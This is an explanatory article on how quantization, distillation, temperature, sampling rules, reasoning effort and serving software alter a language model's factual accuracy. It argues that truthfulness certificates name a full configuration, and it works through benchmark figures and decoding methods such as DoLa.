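# Quantization, distillation and decoding settings as hidden changes to a language model's factual accuracy

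## What does a truthfulness certificate certify, and what does a model's name leave out?

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Companies sell access to these models under product names, and buyers and testers tend to assume that each name refers to a single, unchanging model.

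A provider may serve several versions of a model under one name. It may store every weight in 16 bits, a common format, or round the weights to 4 bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware (quantization). It may substitute a smaller "mini" model trained to imitate the large one (distillation). Or it may keep the original weights and raise the temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely to appear. Suppose an assessor tested the 16-bit version at a low temperature and certified its factual accuracy. Customers of all four versions would see the same model name on the certificate, even though the assessor tested only one version.

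Some of this variety is public. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the company's technical description of its 2025 model, lists six labels under that name: a fast model called gpt-5-main and its mini version, a "thinking" model with mini and nano versions, and gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the thinking model set to run extra computation in parallel. None of the labels specifies a number format or a temperature. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking gets 55% right and the nano version 11%, according to *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a third-party leaderboard from Wizwand. This is a weak source, though its figures for the mini version match OpenAI's own. The leaderboard does not specify whether the small versions are distillations of the large one.

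### The parts of a certificate

A truthfulness certificate is a statement by a developer or assessor that a system meets a stated level of factual accuracy on a stated kind of question, with stated confidence. One sentence can hold all of it:

> When *the system* answers questions from *the population*, *the scorer* marks fewer than *the threshold* of the answers wrong, and the assessor claims this with *the confidence*.

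The population is the kind of question the test represents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its population in detail. The test has 6,000 English-language questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering, all hard enough that only an expert should know the answer. An error rate on such a set is a poor guide to the error rate on everyday questions, which are easier.

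The scorer is often another language model. For SimpleQA, a prompted version of ChatGPT compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). OpenAI estimates the error rate of the dataset itself at about 3%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how a scorer's mistakes shift the result. If the scorer flags a share TPR of the wrong answers and a share FPR of the right ones, a system with true failure rate *R* will appear to fail at the rate FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *R*. For example, if a scorer catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones, a true failure rate of 25% will appear as 30%. Feng and colleagues therefore measure both shares on a small set of human-graded answers and adjust the threshold to match.

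In the same paper, certification is a statistical test that starts from the assumption that the system's failure rate is at or above the threshold. At 95% confidence, the assessor certifies the system only if a system that bad would produce results this good at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 questions, error-free scoring and a threshold of 27%, the system is certified with 246 wrong answers but not with 247, because the assessor has to allow a margin of about 2.3 percentage points for sampling error.

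Feng and colleagues define symbols for the questions, the answers, the scorer's verdicts, the threshold and the tolerated error, but they call the system under test only "the language model". Jackson and colleagues name their systems, sometimes with a level of reasoning effort, as in GPT-5 (high) and GPT-5 (minimal), but they state neither the temperature nor the number format. They do print the instruction that every model received before each question, which was that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A company that deploys one of these models without that instruction is running a system they did not test.

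A truthfulness certificate should name a *configuration*, which is everything that fixes how a system answers: the weights, the number format, the decoding settings (the rules for choosing each token), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the serving software. Some mathematical work already assumes this. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) starts from a guarantee about a set of answers. A model produces several candidate answers to a prompt, a verifier scores them, and a rule keeps some of them. The guarantee is that the kept set contains at least one correct answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The definition requires "a fixed generator", which is a fixed assignment of probabilities to possible answers. Rounding the weights, substituting a student model or raising the temperature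 changes those probabilities, so the assessor would have to establish the guarantee again.

### The proposal in *Truthful AI*

The idea of certifying AI systems against truthfulness standards traces to *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021). People restrain lying through social norms and through laws against defamation, perjury and fraud. Evans and colleagues argue that AI systems differ from people in ways that make more precise standards possible. They propose certification before a system's release and adjudication after it. To certify a system, an assessor would run it on representative inputs and count falsehoods per claim, per question or per conversation. The choice of unit can greatly change the result. If one of a biography's twenty claims is false, the error rate is 5% by claims and 100% by answers.

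*Truthful AI* raises the question of how anyone would know that the deployed system is the one that passed certification. The gap between a model's name and its configuration has therefore been an issue since the original proposal. The paper also notes that a silent system is trivially truthful, so a system can easily meet a standard that only counts falsehoods by answering less.

*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that a standard meant to require truth in practice requires credibility, which is whatever the certification process accepts. A developer who optimises for passing may therefore not be optimising for truth. This applies to any real test. Naming the scorer in the certificate doesn't solve the problem, but it lets readers see whose judgement of truth the figure rests on.

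### From weights to a chosen word

A model turns a question into an answer in a short loop. It multiplies the weights with numbers that represent the text so far, layer after layer, and the last layer yields one score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *z* stands for the scores and *T* for the temperature. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the loop runs again.

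Suppose the question is the capital of Australia and the only possible answers are Canberra, with a score of 2, Sydney, with 1, and Melbourne, with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives Canberra every time. Sampling at random from the same probabilities produces a wrong answer about one time in three, even though the model ranks Canberra first.

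The three hidden changes enter this loop at different places.

- Distillation replaces the weights with those of another, usually smaller, model.
- Quantization keeps the model but rounds its weights, and in some versions the intermediate values too, so that the scores come out slightly different.
- Decoding settings leave the weights alone and act at the end, on the probabilities and on the choice of token.

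Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows the effect of the last step. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, so no choice among the three would have helped, whereas in the Canberra example the decoding rule alone determines whether the answer is right.

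### False or unsupported

Both of those examples are closed-book questions, which a model answers from its weights alone, without documents or search. In much commercial use, the model instead has to answer from a contract or a set of search results. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes a case where faithfulness to the source conflicts with factual accuracy. A user supplies an out-of-date text that names a former office-holder and asks who holds the office now. Repeating the old name would be faithful to the text but false, while the successor's name may well be right but has no support in the text. The old name would be the right answer if the user had asked only whom the text names.

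Researchers use the word *hallucination* for both failures and have not settled on one meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) shows that the term first meant text unfaithful to a given source and later widened to include plain factual error. It finds that most papers report a single error rate without separating types of error. *HalluLens* (2025) defines factuality as agreement with established knowledge of the world, and hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data. By that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data has not hallucinated, even though its answer is false. The definition is therefore unsuitable for a truthfulness certificate, because the outdated answer still misinforms the customer. In the rest of this section, *hallucination* means a false answer to a closed-book question.

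Even then, the count depends on the scorer's rules, and a stricter scorer would report a higher error rate for the same answers. The grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguish a detail that is absent from the reference answer from one that contradicts it, and they class a vague wrong answer as incorrect but not as a hallucination. Jackson and colleagues grade an answer as partially correct if it is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8.

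### Which configuration is more truthful?

Suppose an assessor puts the same 1,000 closed-book questions to two configurations sold under one name. Configuration A answers 600 correctly and 250 wrongly, and abstains on the other 150, for instance by replying "I don't know". Configuration B answers 560 correctly and 200 wrongly, and abstains on 240. B's closed-book accuracy is lower, at 56% against 60%, but it also gives fewer wrong answers.

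How much lower B's error rate is than A's depends on the denominator. Per question asked, the error rates are 25% for A and 20% for B. Among attempted answers, they are 29.4% (250 of 850) and 26.3% (200 of 760). Huang points out that the error rate per question equals coverage, the share of questions the system attempts, times the error rate among attempts. This gives 0.85 × 0.294 = 0.25 for A and 0.76 × 0.263 = 0.20 for B. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it did not attempt. That rate is 62.5% for A and 45.5% for B, a gap of 17 percentage points, compared with 5 per question asked.

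Jackson and colleagues also combine right and wrong answers in one index, the number right minus the number wrong per hundred questions. A scores 35 and B scores 36, so B leads narrowly. The order depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. They mention that a later version of the index might subtract only half a point, which would put A ahead by 47.5 to 46. The two configurations tie when the penalty is 0.8 points. A hospital would reasonably set it higher than that, and a quiz app lower.

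Real systems differ by more than this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. The table includes both models, the invented pair, and gpt-5-thinking from Wizwand's listing. The abstentions for gpt-5-thinking were calculated by subtraction.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among attempted | Right minus wrong |
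|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 60% | 25% | 15% | 29.4% | 35 |
| Configuration B | 56% | 20% | 24% | 26.3% | 36 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42.1% | 15 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54.2% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75.8% | −51 |

o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI attributes this to scoreboards that count only right answers, which reward guessing. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. A single error rate isn't enough to compare the two GPT-5 models either. The mini version makes fewer false statements per question than the full model (26% against 40%), but only because it declines to answer more than half the questions, and it is wrong more often than the full model when it does answer.

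Two models with the same accuracy can hallucinate at different rates if one abstains more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of facts about entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference descriptions 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained more. Caution can also leave many questions unanswered. On the same test, GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions. A model can still rank well on the right-minus-wrong index by abstaining. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among their 36 systems.

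An assessor who counts each answer only as a pass or a failure must therefore state on the certificate whether an abstention is a failure. If it is, configuration A fails on 40% of the questions and B on 44%; if not, A fails on 25% and B on 20%. This choice can determine which configuration the assessor certifies. With a perfect scorer and 95% confidence, only A's results support the claim "at least 57% right", and only B's support "fewer than 27% wrong", since A's 250 errors exceed the 246 that the test allows. A provider could earn the first certificate with A and then switch its customers to B without changing the model's name. It could truthfully report that its error rate had fallen, even though the new system fails the certified claim.

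## Does a lower temperature make answers more accurate?

Temperature is the easiest part of a configuration to change, because a provider can set it differently for every request. Developers who want factual answers commonly set it to zero. Most measurements show that this makes short answers more accurate in models that do not reason at length first, though often by only a few percentage points. The evidence that it reduces made-up answers is weaker. At temperature zero, a model also sometimes repeats itself until it reaches its output limit.

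### How temperature changes the odds

Dividing the softmax formula for one token by the same formula for another gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

A lower temperature widens the gap between the two tokens' scores but never changes their order. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so serving software uses greedy decoding instead.

Suppose three candidates for the next token have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Their probabilities depend on the temperature as follows (rounding makes one row add up to 101%).

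| Setting | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Temperature 1 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Greedy (temperature 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A lower temperature helps when the model's most probable token is the right one, and greedy decoding then picks it every time. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case, in which greedy decoding selects a correct token that has a probability of 0.51, while random sampling may miss it. If the right token ranks second, with a probability of 0.31, greedy decoding never picks it, however often the user asks, but sampling at temperature 1 picks it 31% of the time.

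The average effect depends on which case is more common. If a large set of questions all have exactly these scores, and the right token ranks first in some and second in the rest, greedy decoding gives more right answers than sampling at temperature 1 when the first-ranked token is right in more than 38% of them. A well-calibrated model's probabilities match how often each token is right. For such a model, the first-ranked token is right 51% of the time, so greedy decoding scores 51%, while sampling scores 43% at temperature 0.5 and 39% at temperature 1.

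Real models are not perfectly calibrated. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* that greedy decoding can still be the best choice if the miscalibration is small enough. They compare the model's confidence in its top answer with its confidence in the answers that sampling would produce. If the average difference is at least as large as the two calibration errors combined, the top answer must be right more often than a sampled one. An assessor can estimate these quantities from a small set of questions with known answers. A model that doesn't meet this condition may still do best with greedy decoding.

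### Rules that cut off the tail

Most sampling rules discard unlikely tokens and then draw from the rest in proportion to their probabilities. They differ in how they decide which tokens to discard.

- Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 2, the example loses its third token, and the first rises from 51% to 62%.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. With *p* = 0.8 it keeps two tokens, because 51% and 31% make 82%; with *p* = 0.9 it keeps all three. Factual-nucleus sampling is a variant that tightens the cut as a sentence proceeds.
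- Min-p sets the cut at a fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.5, the cut at temperature 1 falls at 25% and two tokens survive.

These rules interact with the temperature. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 67% and the min-p cutoff rises to 33%, so only the top token stays above it. The model then decodes greedily, even though the temperature is set to 0.5. Two providers can therefore report the same temperature but use different decoding rules.

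Beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the ones with the highest total probability, with no random draw. Suppose the first token in the example has a continuation with a probability of 40%, and the second has one with a probability of 90%. The two-step answers then have probabilities of about 20% and 28%. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces the less probable answer, while a beam of two finds the more probable one.

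Beam search improves the factual consistency of summaries. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had four models write one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. They scored the summaries with AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports the text. Beam search scored highest, greedy decoding second and random sampling lowest for every model on both kinds of text. On news articles, the respective scores were 86.1, 83.6 and 67.3 for Llama-3.2, and 61.9, 58.9 and 19.2 for BART, an older summarisation model. For these two models, beam search scored two or three points above greedy decoding, while random sampling scored about 16 and 40 points below it.

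In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that greedy decoding did better than beam search on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. Greedy decoding got 83.1% right and the best beam search got 81.4%. Most ChartQA answers are a single number or word, so beam search has little to search through. That explains why it doesn't improve accuracy, but not why it lowers it by 1.7 points.

### Thirty-five models at four temperatures

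Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a much larger test, using questions about supplied documents. It covered 35 models with publicly downloadable weights, ranging from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. There were eight runs at each setting, and the runs used 172 billion tokens in total. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company. No one has yet replicated the results with a different test.

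A program fills a database with invented people, companies and facts, then writes the documents from templates. It uses no language model, and because every correct answer is known in advance, it can score replies without a human or model as judge. Some questions ask for a fact from a single document, and accuracy on these is called *grounding*. Others require *aggregation*, such as counting or adding up facts from several documents. Trap questions ask about people or things that appear in none of the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. The *fabrication rate* is the share of traps that a model answers with something specific. *Faithfulness* covers both the single-document questions and the traps.

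Roig counted which temperature gave the best result in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Aggregation | 51 | 39 |
| Faithfulness | 49 | 41 |
| Grounding | 42 | 48 |
| Fabrication (lowest rate) | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes from the last row that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for the majority of models. The majority is small (48 of 90 combinations), and the comparison favours the higher settings because it matches zero against the best of three alternatives. If all four temperatures were equally good, zero would have the lowest fabrication rate in only about 22 combinations. It had the lowest rate in 42, nearly twice as many. A developer also has to pick one temperature in advance, and the table does not show how often any single higher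 setting, such as 0.7, beats zero. The 48 combinations therefore show that zero does not guarantee the lowest rate, but they give no good reason to raise the temperature to reduce fabrication.

The same reasoning strengthens the case for a temperature of zero when measuring overall accuracy, where it gave the best result in 54 combinations, compared with an expected 22. But the advantage is small. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points. With 200,000 tokens, most gaps were below 2 points. These figures overstate the effect, because the best and worst of four noisy measurements will differ somewhat even if temperature makes no difference.

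A few models, both small and large, were more sensitive. At 32,000 tokens, the gap reached 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Llama 3.1 405B. Aggregation varied most, by 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B at 32,000 tokens and by 11.9 for GLM 4.6 at 128,000. An assessor therefore can't assume that a given model will vary by only the typical 2 points.

The choice of model mattered far more than temperature. At 32,000 tokens and each model's best settings, overall accuracy ranged from 24.8% for Llama 3.2 1B to 97.4% for GLM 4.5. GLM 4.5 also had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%, while the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the traps. Only seven of the 35 models had a rate below 10%.

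A model can be good at finding facts but bad at recognising that a fact is missing. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of the single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%, but their lowest fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. Roig argues that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size, and cites the Llama 3.1 models, whose lowest rates were 40.0% with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. The largest of the three fabricated least, but the rate did not fall steadily with size.

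Fabrication rates rose with document length for most models. The lowest rate for any model was 3.2% at 128,000 tokens and 10.3% at 200,000. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 13.8% at 128,000 and 69.5% at 200,000. No temperature change in the study had an effect that large.

### Endless loops at temperature zero

In Roig's data, the clearest argument against temperature zero is that the model more often gets stuck repeating a phrase until the reply reaches the maximum length unfinished. Greedy decoding cannot leave such a loop once the repeated words are the most probable ones. Suppose the loop has a 90% chance of continuing at each step. Greedy decoding continues it every time, whereas sampling at temperature 1 has only about a 0.5% chance of staying in it for 50 tokens.

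At 32,000 tokens, loops were rare at every temperature except in a few small models. Roig lists ten models with notable loop rates, nine of them at longer lengths, and in eight of the ten the rate fell at every step from temperature 0 to 1. The largest ratio came from GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, where loops were 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at 1 (2.59% of replies against 0.05%). Loops were a bigger practical problem for Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, where they left 14.1% of queries without a usable reply at temperature 0 and 2.1% at 1.

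Even a low rate of looping causes many failures in a busy service. GLM 4.7 looped on 0.29% of replies at 128,000 tokens and temperature zero. Roig estimates that at this rate, a company with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day would see about 640 failed queries a month.

A model stuck in a loop has failed, but it hasn't necessarily said anything false, so temperature zero could do better under a certificate that limits only false answers, even where it leaves more customers without an answer. Roig suggests 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. The loop rates for long documents support that advice, though the fabrication counts provide little further support.

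### Number formats, servers and software versions

In the same study, Roig ran one model, Qwen3 235B, in both its original number format and FP8, which uses 8 bits per number. The results below for 32,000-token documents are at temperature zero, and those for longer documents are at each version's most accurate setting. H200 and MI300X are server chips from Nvidia and AMD.

| Test | Fabrication, original | Fabrication, FP8 | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FP8 |
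|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, H200 | 22.8% | 25.3% | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| 32,000 tokens, MI300X | 20.2% | 24.3% | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| 128,000 tokens | 22.1% | 23.5% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| 200,000 tokens | 35.7% | 34.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

On short documents, the FP8 version did slightly worse than the original on both H200 and MI300X hardware. On longer documents, the two versions had almost the same accuracy and no consistent gap in fabrication. Even the short-document result is hard to interpret because results vary between servers. Roig ran the original version on two servers with the same H200 hardware and measured fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%. That 2.4-point difference is as large as the gap between the two formats on H200, though smaller than the 4.1-point gap on MI300X. These results also come from only one model, which is not enough to judge FP8.

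An assessor who finds a 2-point difference in accuracy between a certified and a deployed configuration first has to rule out ordinary variation between servers. Roig compares the effect of temperature with the effect of switching between H200 and MI300X GPUs, and reports that temperature moved accuracy 1.3 to 9.4 times as much in six models. The comparison is uneven because the temperature figure is a range over four settings, while the GPU figure is a difference between two. Noise alone would make the temperature figure about 1.8 times as large on average. The lowest ratio, 1.3 for Qwen3 235B, is therefore no evidence of a temperature effect, but the 9.4 for DeepSeek V3 is much harder to attribute to noise.

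Results generally agreed across hardware platforms, except for DeepSeek V3.1. At 32,000 tokens on MI300X, it fabricated answers to 14.4% of the traps at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.7 alike. On H200, the rate was 6.4% at temperature 0 and rose gradually to 8.4% at higher temperatures. Roig suspects the serving software. Both platforms ran vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, but the MI300X servers used a build from October 2025 and the H200 servers used one from December. In Roig's earlier work, this model did worse on H200, and the difference disappeared once the vLLM versions matched.

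This explanation is plausible but untested, because Roig did not rerun the MI300X servers with the newer build. At 128,000 tokens the anomaly was gone, and fabrication on MI300X rose normally with temperature, from 7.7% to 9.8%. If the explanation is right, a routine software update changed one model's fabrication rate by 8 points, four times the median effect of temperature on accuracy, while the model's weights and temperature stayed the same.

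### Why some studies find a stronger effect

Other studies find that higher temperatures clearly reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested three models that answer questions about images, using three sets of questions and temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0. Greedy decoding beat the best of six sampling rules by more than one standard deviation in 24 of the 27 settings, even though the sampling rules had the advantage of being tuned on the same questions. Sampling won in only one setting, where LLaVA-1.5 scored 35.7% with top-p and 34.8% with greedy decoding. This model was also the worst calibrated in its top answers, which fits the theory.

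The range of temperatures tested explains much of the contrast with Roig. On ChartQA, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model got 83.1% right with greedy decoding, 79.6% at temperature 0.7, 76.1% at 1.0 and 48.3% at 2.0. The largest drop came above 1.0, the highest temperature Roig tested. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for conversations in which a model has to rely on a supplied text. The rate of false or unsupported replies stayed low and fairly stable at low temperatures, then rose sharply. A study that tests only temperatures at which the error rate is fairly stable will find no consistent trend.

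The figures from Luo and colleagues rely on a model's judgments, which matched the reference labels on 86% of test items, and those labels came largely from GPT-4. These limitations affect the overall level of the figures more than how they change with temperature, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes at every temperature.

The temperature range can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-VL had already lost 7 points on ChartQA by temperature 1.0. The same model lost only 2 points on MMLU, a text-only multiple-choice test, falling from 73.2% to 71.2%. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, whereas a figure read from a chart can run to several tokens, and each sampled token is another chance for an error. If sampling added a 1% risk of error at every token, an answer of five tokens would go wrong 5% of the time, compared with 26% for 30 tokens and 87% for 200. Real risks vary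 from token to token, and a bad choice of word is often harmless, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a small risk can grow.

Long lists show this growth most directly. Ivgi and colleagues gave models no documents and asked them for 25 answers to questions that have at most 15 correct ones, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. The lists tended to start with correct items, followed by false ones and then repeats. When they raised the temperature of Pythia-12B, an older open model, its lists contained fewer repeats, more false items and fewer correct ones. The trend was the same in other models and with top-p sampling.

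Part of the rise in false items comes from the format. The Olympic rings have only five colours, so a model that fills all 25 places has to use the other 20 for repeats or false answers. Greedy decoding fills more of them with repeats, which Ivgi and colleagues do not count as hallucinations. Sampling replaces repeats with new items, which are usually false. The format does not explain the loss of correct items, which is a real effect of randomness.

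The effect of temperature also depends on the task, especially when the right response is to say that the answer isn't there. Suppose a model at temperature 1 declines to answer such a question 60% of the time. Greedy decoding then declines every time, while sampling fabricates an answer in 40% of attempts. If the model declines only 40% of the time, greedy decoding fabricates an answer every time, and sampling does so in 60% of attempts. Sampling is therefore worse on the first kind of question and better on the second, and over an equal number of each, both methods fabricate answers 50% of the time.

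This would explain why Roig found no temperature that was clearly best for limiting fabrication across models that differ so much in how often they decline. It also suggests that a higher temperature should do the most harm to models that usually decline correctly. DeepSeek V3.1 on H200 fits that prediction, since its fabrication rate is low but rises with temperature, though one model is weak support.

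For conventional models, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 is likely to improve accuracy when answers are short and the correct one is usually the most probable. The expected gain ranges from nothing measurable to several points. Temperatures above 1 are much more likely to seriously reduce accuracy.

### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The decoding rule applies to both the steps and the answer, but the best temperature for each may differ. A random choice among steps may still lead to the same answer, while randomness in the answer itself can make it wrong.

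Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a small open-weight reasoning model, on the same three sets of image questions. Using greedy decoding throughout no longer gave a clear lead. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, it scored 54.1%, while the random sampling rules scored between 51.9% and 54.6% and beam search scored 59.8%. The researchers then kept each rule for the reasoning but switched to greedy decoding for the final answer. That raised accuracy in 20 of 21 comparisons, by up to 2.9 points, though the combination did not always beat greedy decoding throughout. When a system uses different rules for its reasoning and its final answer, a single temperature does not fully describe its decoding settings.

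Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can set these values, but customers of a hosted model can change only the settings that the provider's interface offers. If the interface doesn't offer temperature, the provider still chooses a decoding rule, and an assessor has to ask the provider what it is.

Many reasoning models have another setting, *reasoning effort*, which controls how much a model writes before it answers. It doesn't change the weights or the temperature. Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5 separately at high and minimal effort, and measurements on another model support that choice. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) varied the effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked it 1,200 questions about the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and gave it the text. Some answers were stated in the text, some required arithmetic or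 inference, and some questions had no answer in the text.

Accuracy was 90.8% at low effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high. Going from low to medium removed more than a third of the errors, but going from medium to high reversed almost half of that gain. Tighidet and colleagues repeated the test with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. Accuracy fell to 87.7% at low effort, 89.9% at medium and 88.3% at high, so medium was again the most accurate. In both versions, the 95% confidence intervals for the changes between adjacent levels exclude zero, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

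This result covers one model answering questions about a supplied text. The best level of effort may be different in a closed-book test, where extra reasoning has no document to draw on. The measurements do show that more effort doesn't always improve accuracy. Moving from low to medium effort improved GPT-OSS-20B's score by 3.5 points, more than the 2-point difference between the median model's scores at its best and worst temperatures in Roig's test.

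## Do decoding methods designed for factuality work?

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to choose its top-ranked token, which doesn't help when that token is wrong. Some decoding methods are designed to improve factual accuracy by using further information. Factual-nucleus sampling uses the position in the sentence, DoLa and SLED use the predictions of earlier layers, and context-aware decoding uses the effect of a supplied document on the model's predictions.

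DoLa, a decoding method that later papers often use as a baseline, produced large gains on 2023 models. On newer models, it barely improves accuracy on ordinary factual questions and sometimes lowers it. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark where its gains were largest, it also makes models answer questions they would otherwise have declined, and many of those answers are false. In this section, *hallucination* means a false statement or, when the model works from a supplied document, a statement the document doesn't support.

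### Factual-nucleus sampling

Top-p sampling uses the same value of *p* throughout a sentence. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, suggest that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. One of their models wrote "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", which is false. Nothing in the first four words is false, but once the model has written them, few continuations are true. Factual-nucleus sampling therefore lowers *p* as the sentence proceeds. For the *t*-th token of a sentence, it uses

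$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where *λ* sets the speed of the decay and *ω* is a floor. After each full stop, *p* returns to its starting value.

With *p* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.9 and *ω* = 0.3, the first four values are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, and the floor takes effect at the twelfth token. Suppose the three candidates always have probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19%, as in the earlier temperature example. The rule keeps all three for the first token, two for the second to sixth, and only the most likely one from the seventh onwards, which is the same as greedy decoding.

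Lee and colleagues tested the rule by having a 1.3-billion-parameter model continue short factual prompts. They counted a name, date or similar item as an error if it did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were distinct.

| Rule | Errors | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Factual-nucleus (settings above) | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
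| Top-p with *p* = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |

Factual-nucleus sampling recovers most of the accuracy that top-p sampling loses, and produces far less repetition than greedy decoding. It is no more accurate than greedy decoding, so it is mainly useful for long texts, where repetition is a problem. A provider that already uses greedy decoding for short answers would gain little from it.

The paper's introduction reports a much larger improvement for a model with 530 billion parameters, whose error rate fell from 33.3% to 14.5%. But that improvement also includes the effect of further training on Wikipedia. The retrained model had an error rate of 18.3% with ordinary top-p sampling, so the new sampling rule accounts for only about 4 of the 19 percentage points.

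### DoLa and SLED

A model normally turns only its last layer's output into token probabilities, but the same step can be applied to an earlier layer's output to get that layer's provisional prediction. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) examined these predictions in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. Predictions of simple words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates were still changing in the last few. In their example about the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" has a similar probability in every layer, but the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later ones.

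DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, favours tokens whose probability has risen in this way. It chooses each token in four steps:

1. Compute the last layer's probabilities, *q_N*, and those of a set of candidate earlier layers.
2. Select the earlier layer *M* whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
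3. Discard every token whose last-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token *x* by the logarithm of the ratio between the two layers, and apply the softmax to the scores:

$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

Suppose the last layer gives token A a probability of 0.5 and token B 0.4, while the selected earlier layer gives A 0.5 and B 0.1. Suppose also that only A and B pass the cutoff in step 3, which is 0.05 here. A's ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and B's is 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the softmax gives A 20% and B 80%. Greedy decoding from the last layer alone would pick A, but with DoLa it picks B.

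DoLa corrects a mistake if A is Seattle and B is Olympia, but the same calculation turns a right answer into a wrong one if A is true and B is a popular myth that gains probability only in the later layers. The formula contains no information about which token is true, so it relies on the assumption that probability gained in later layers usually reflects factual knowledge.

The cutoff in step 3 keeps the method from choosing very improbable tokens. Without it, a token whose probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100 and beat both A and B.

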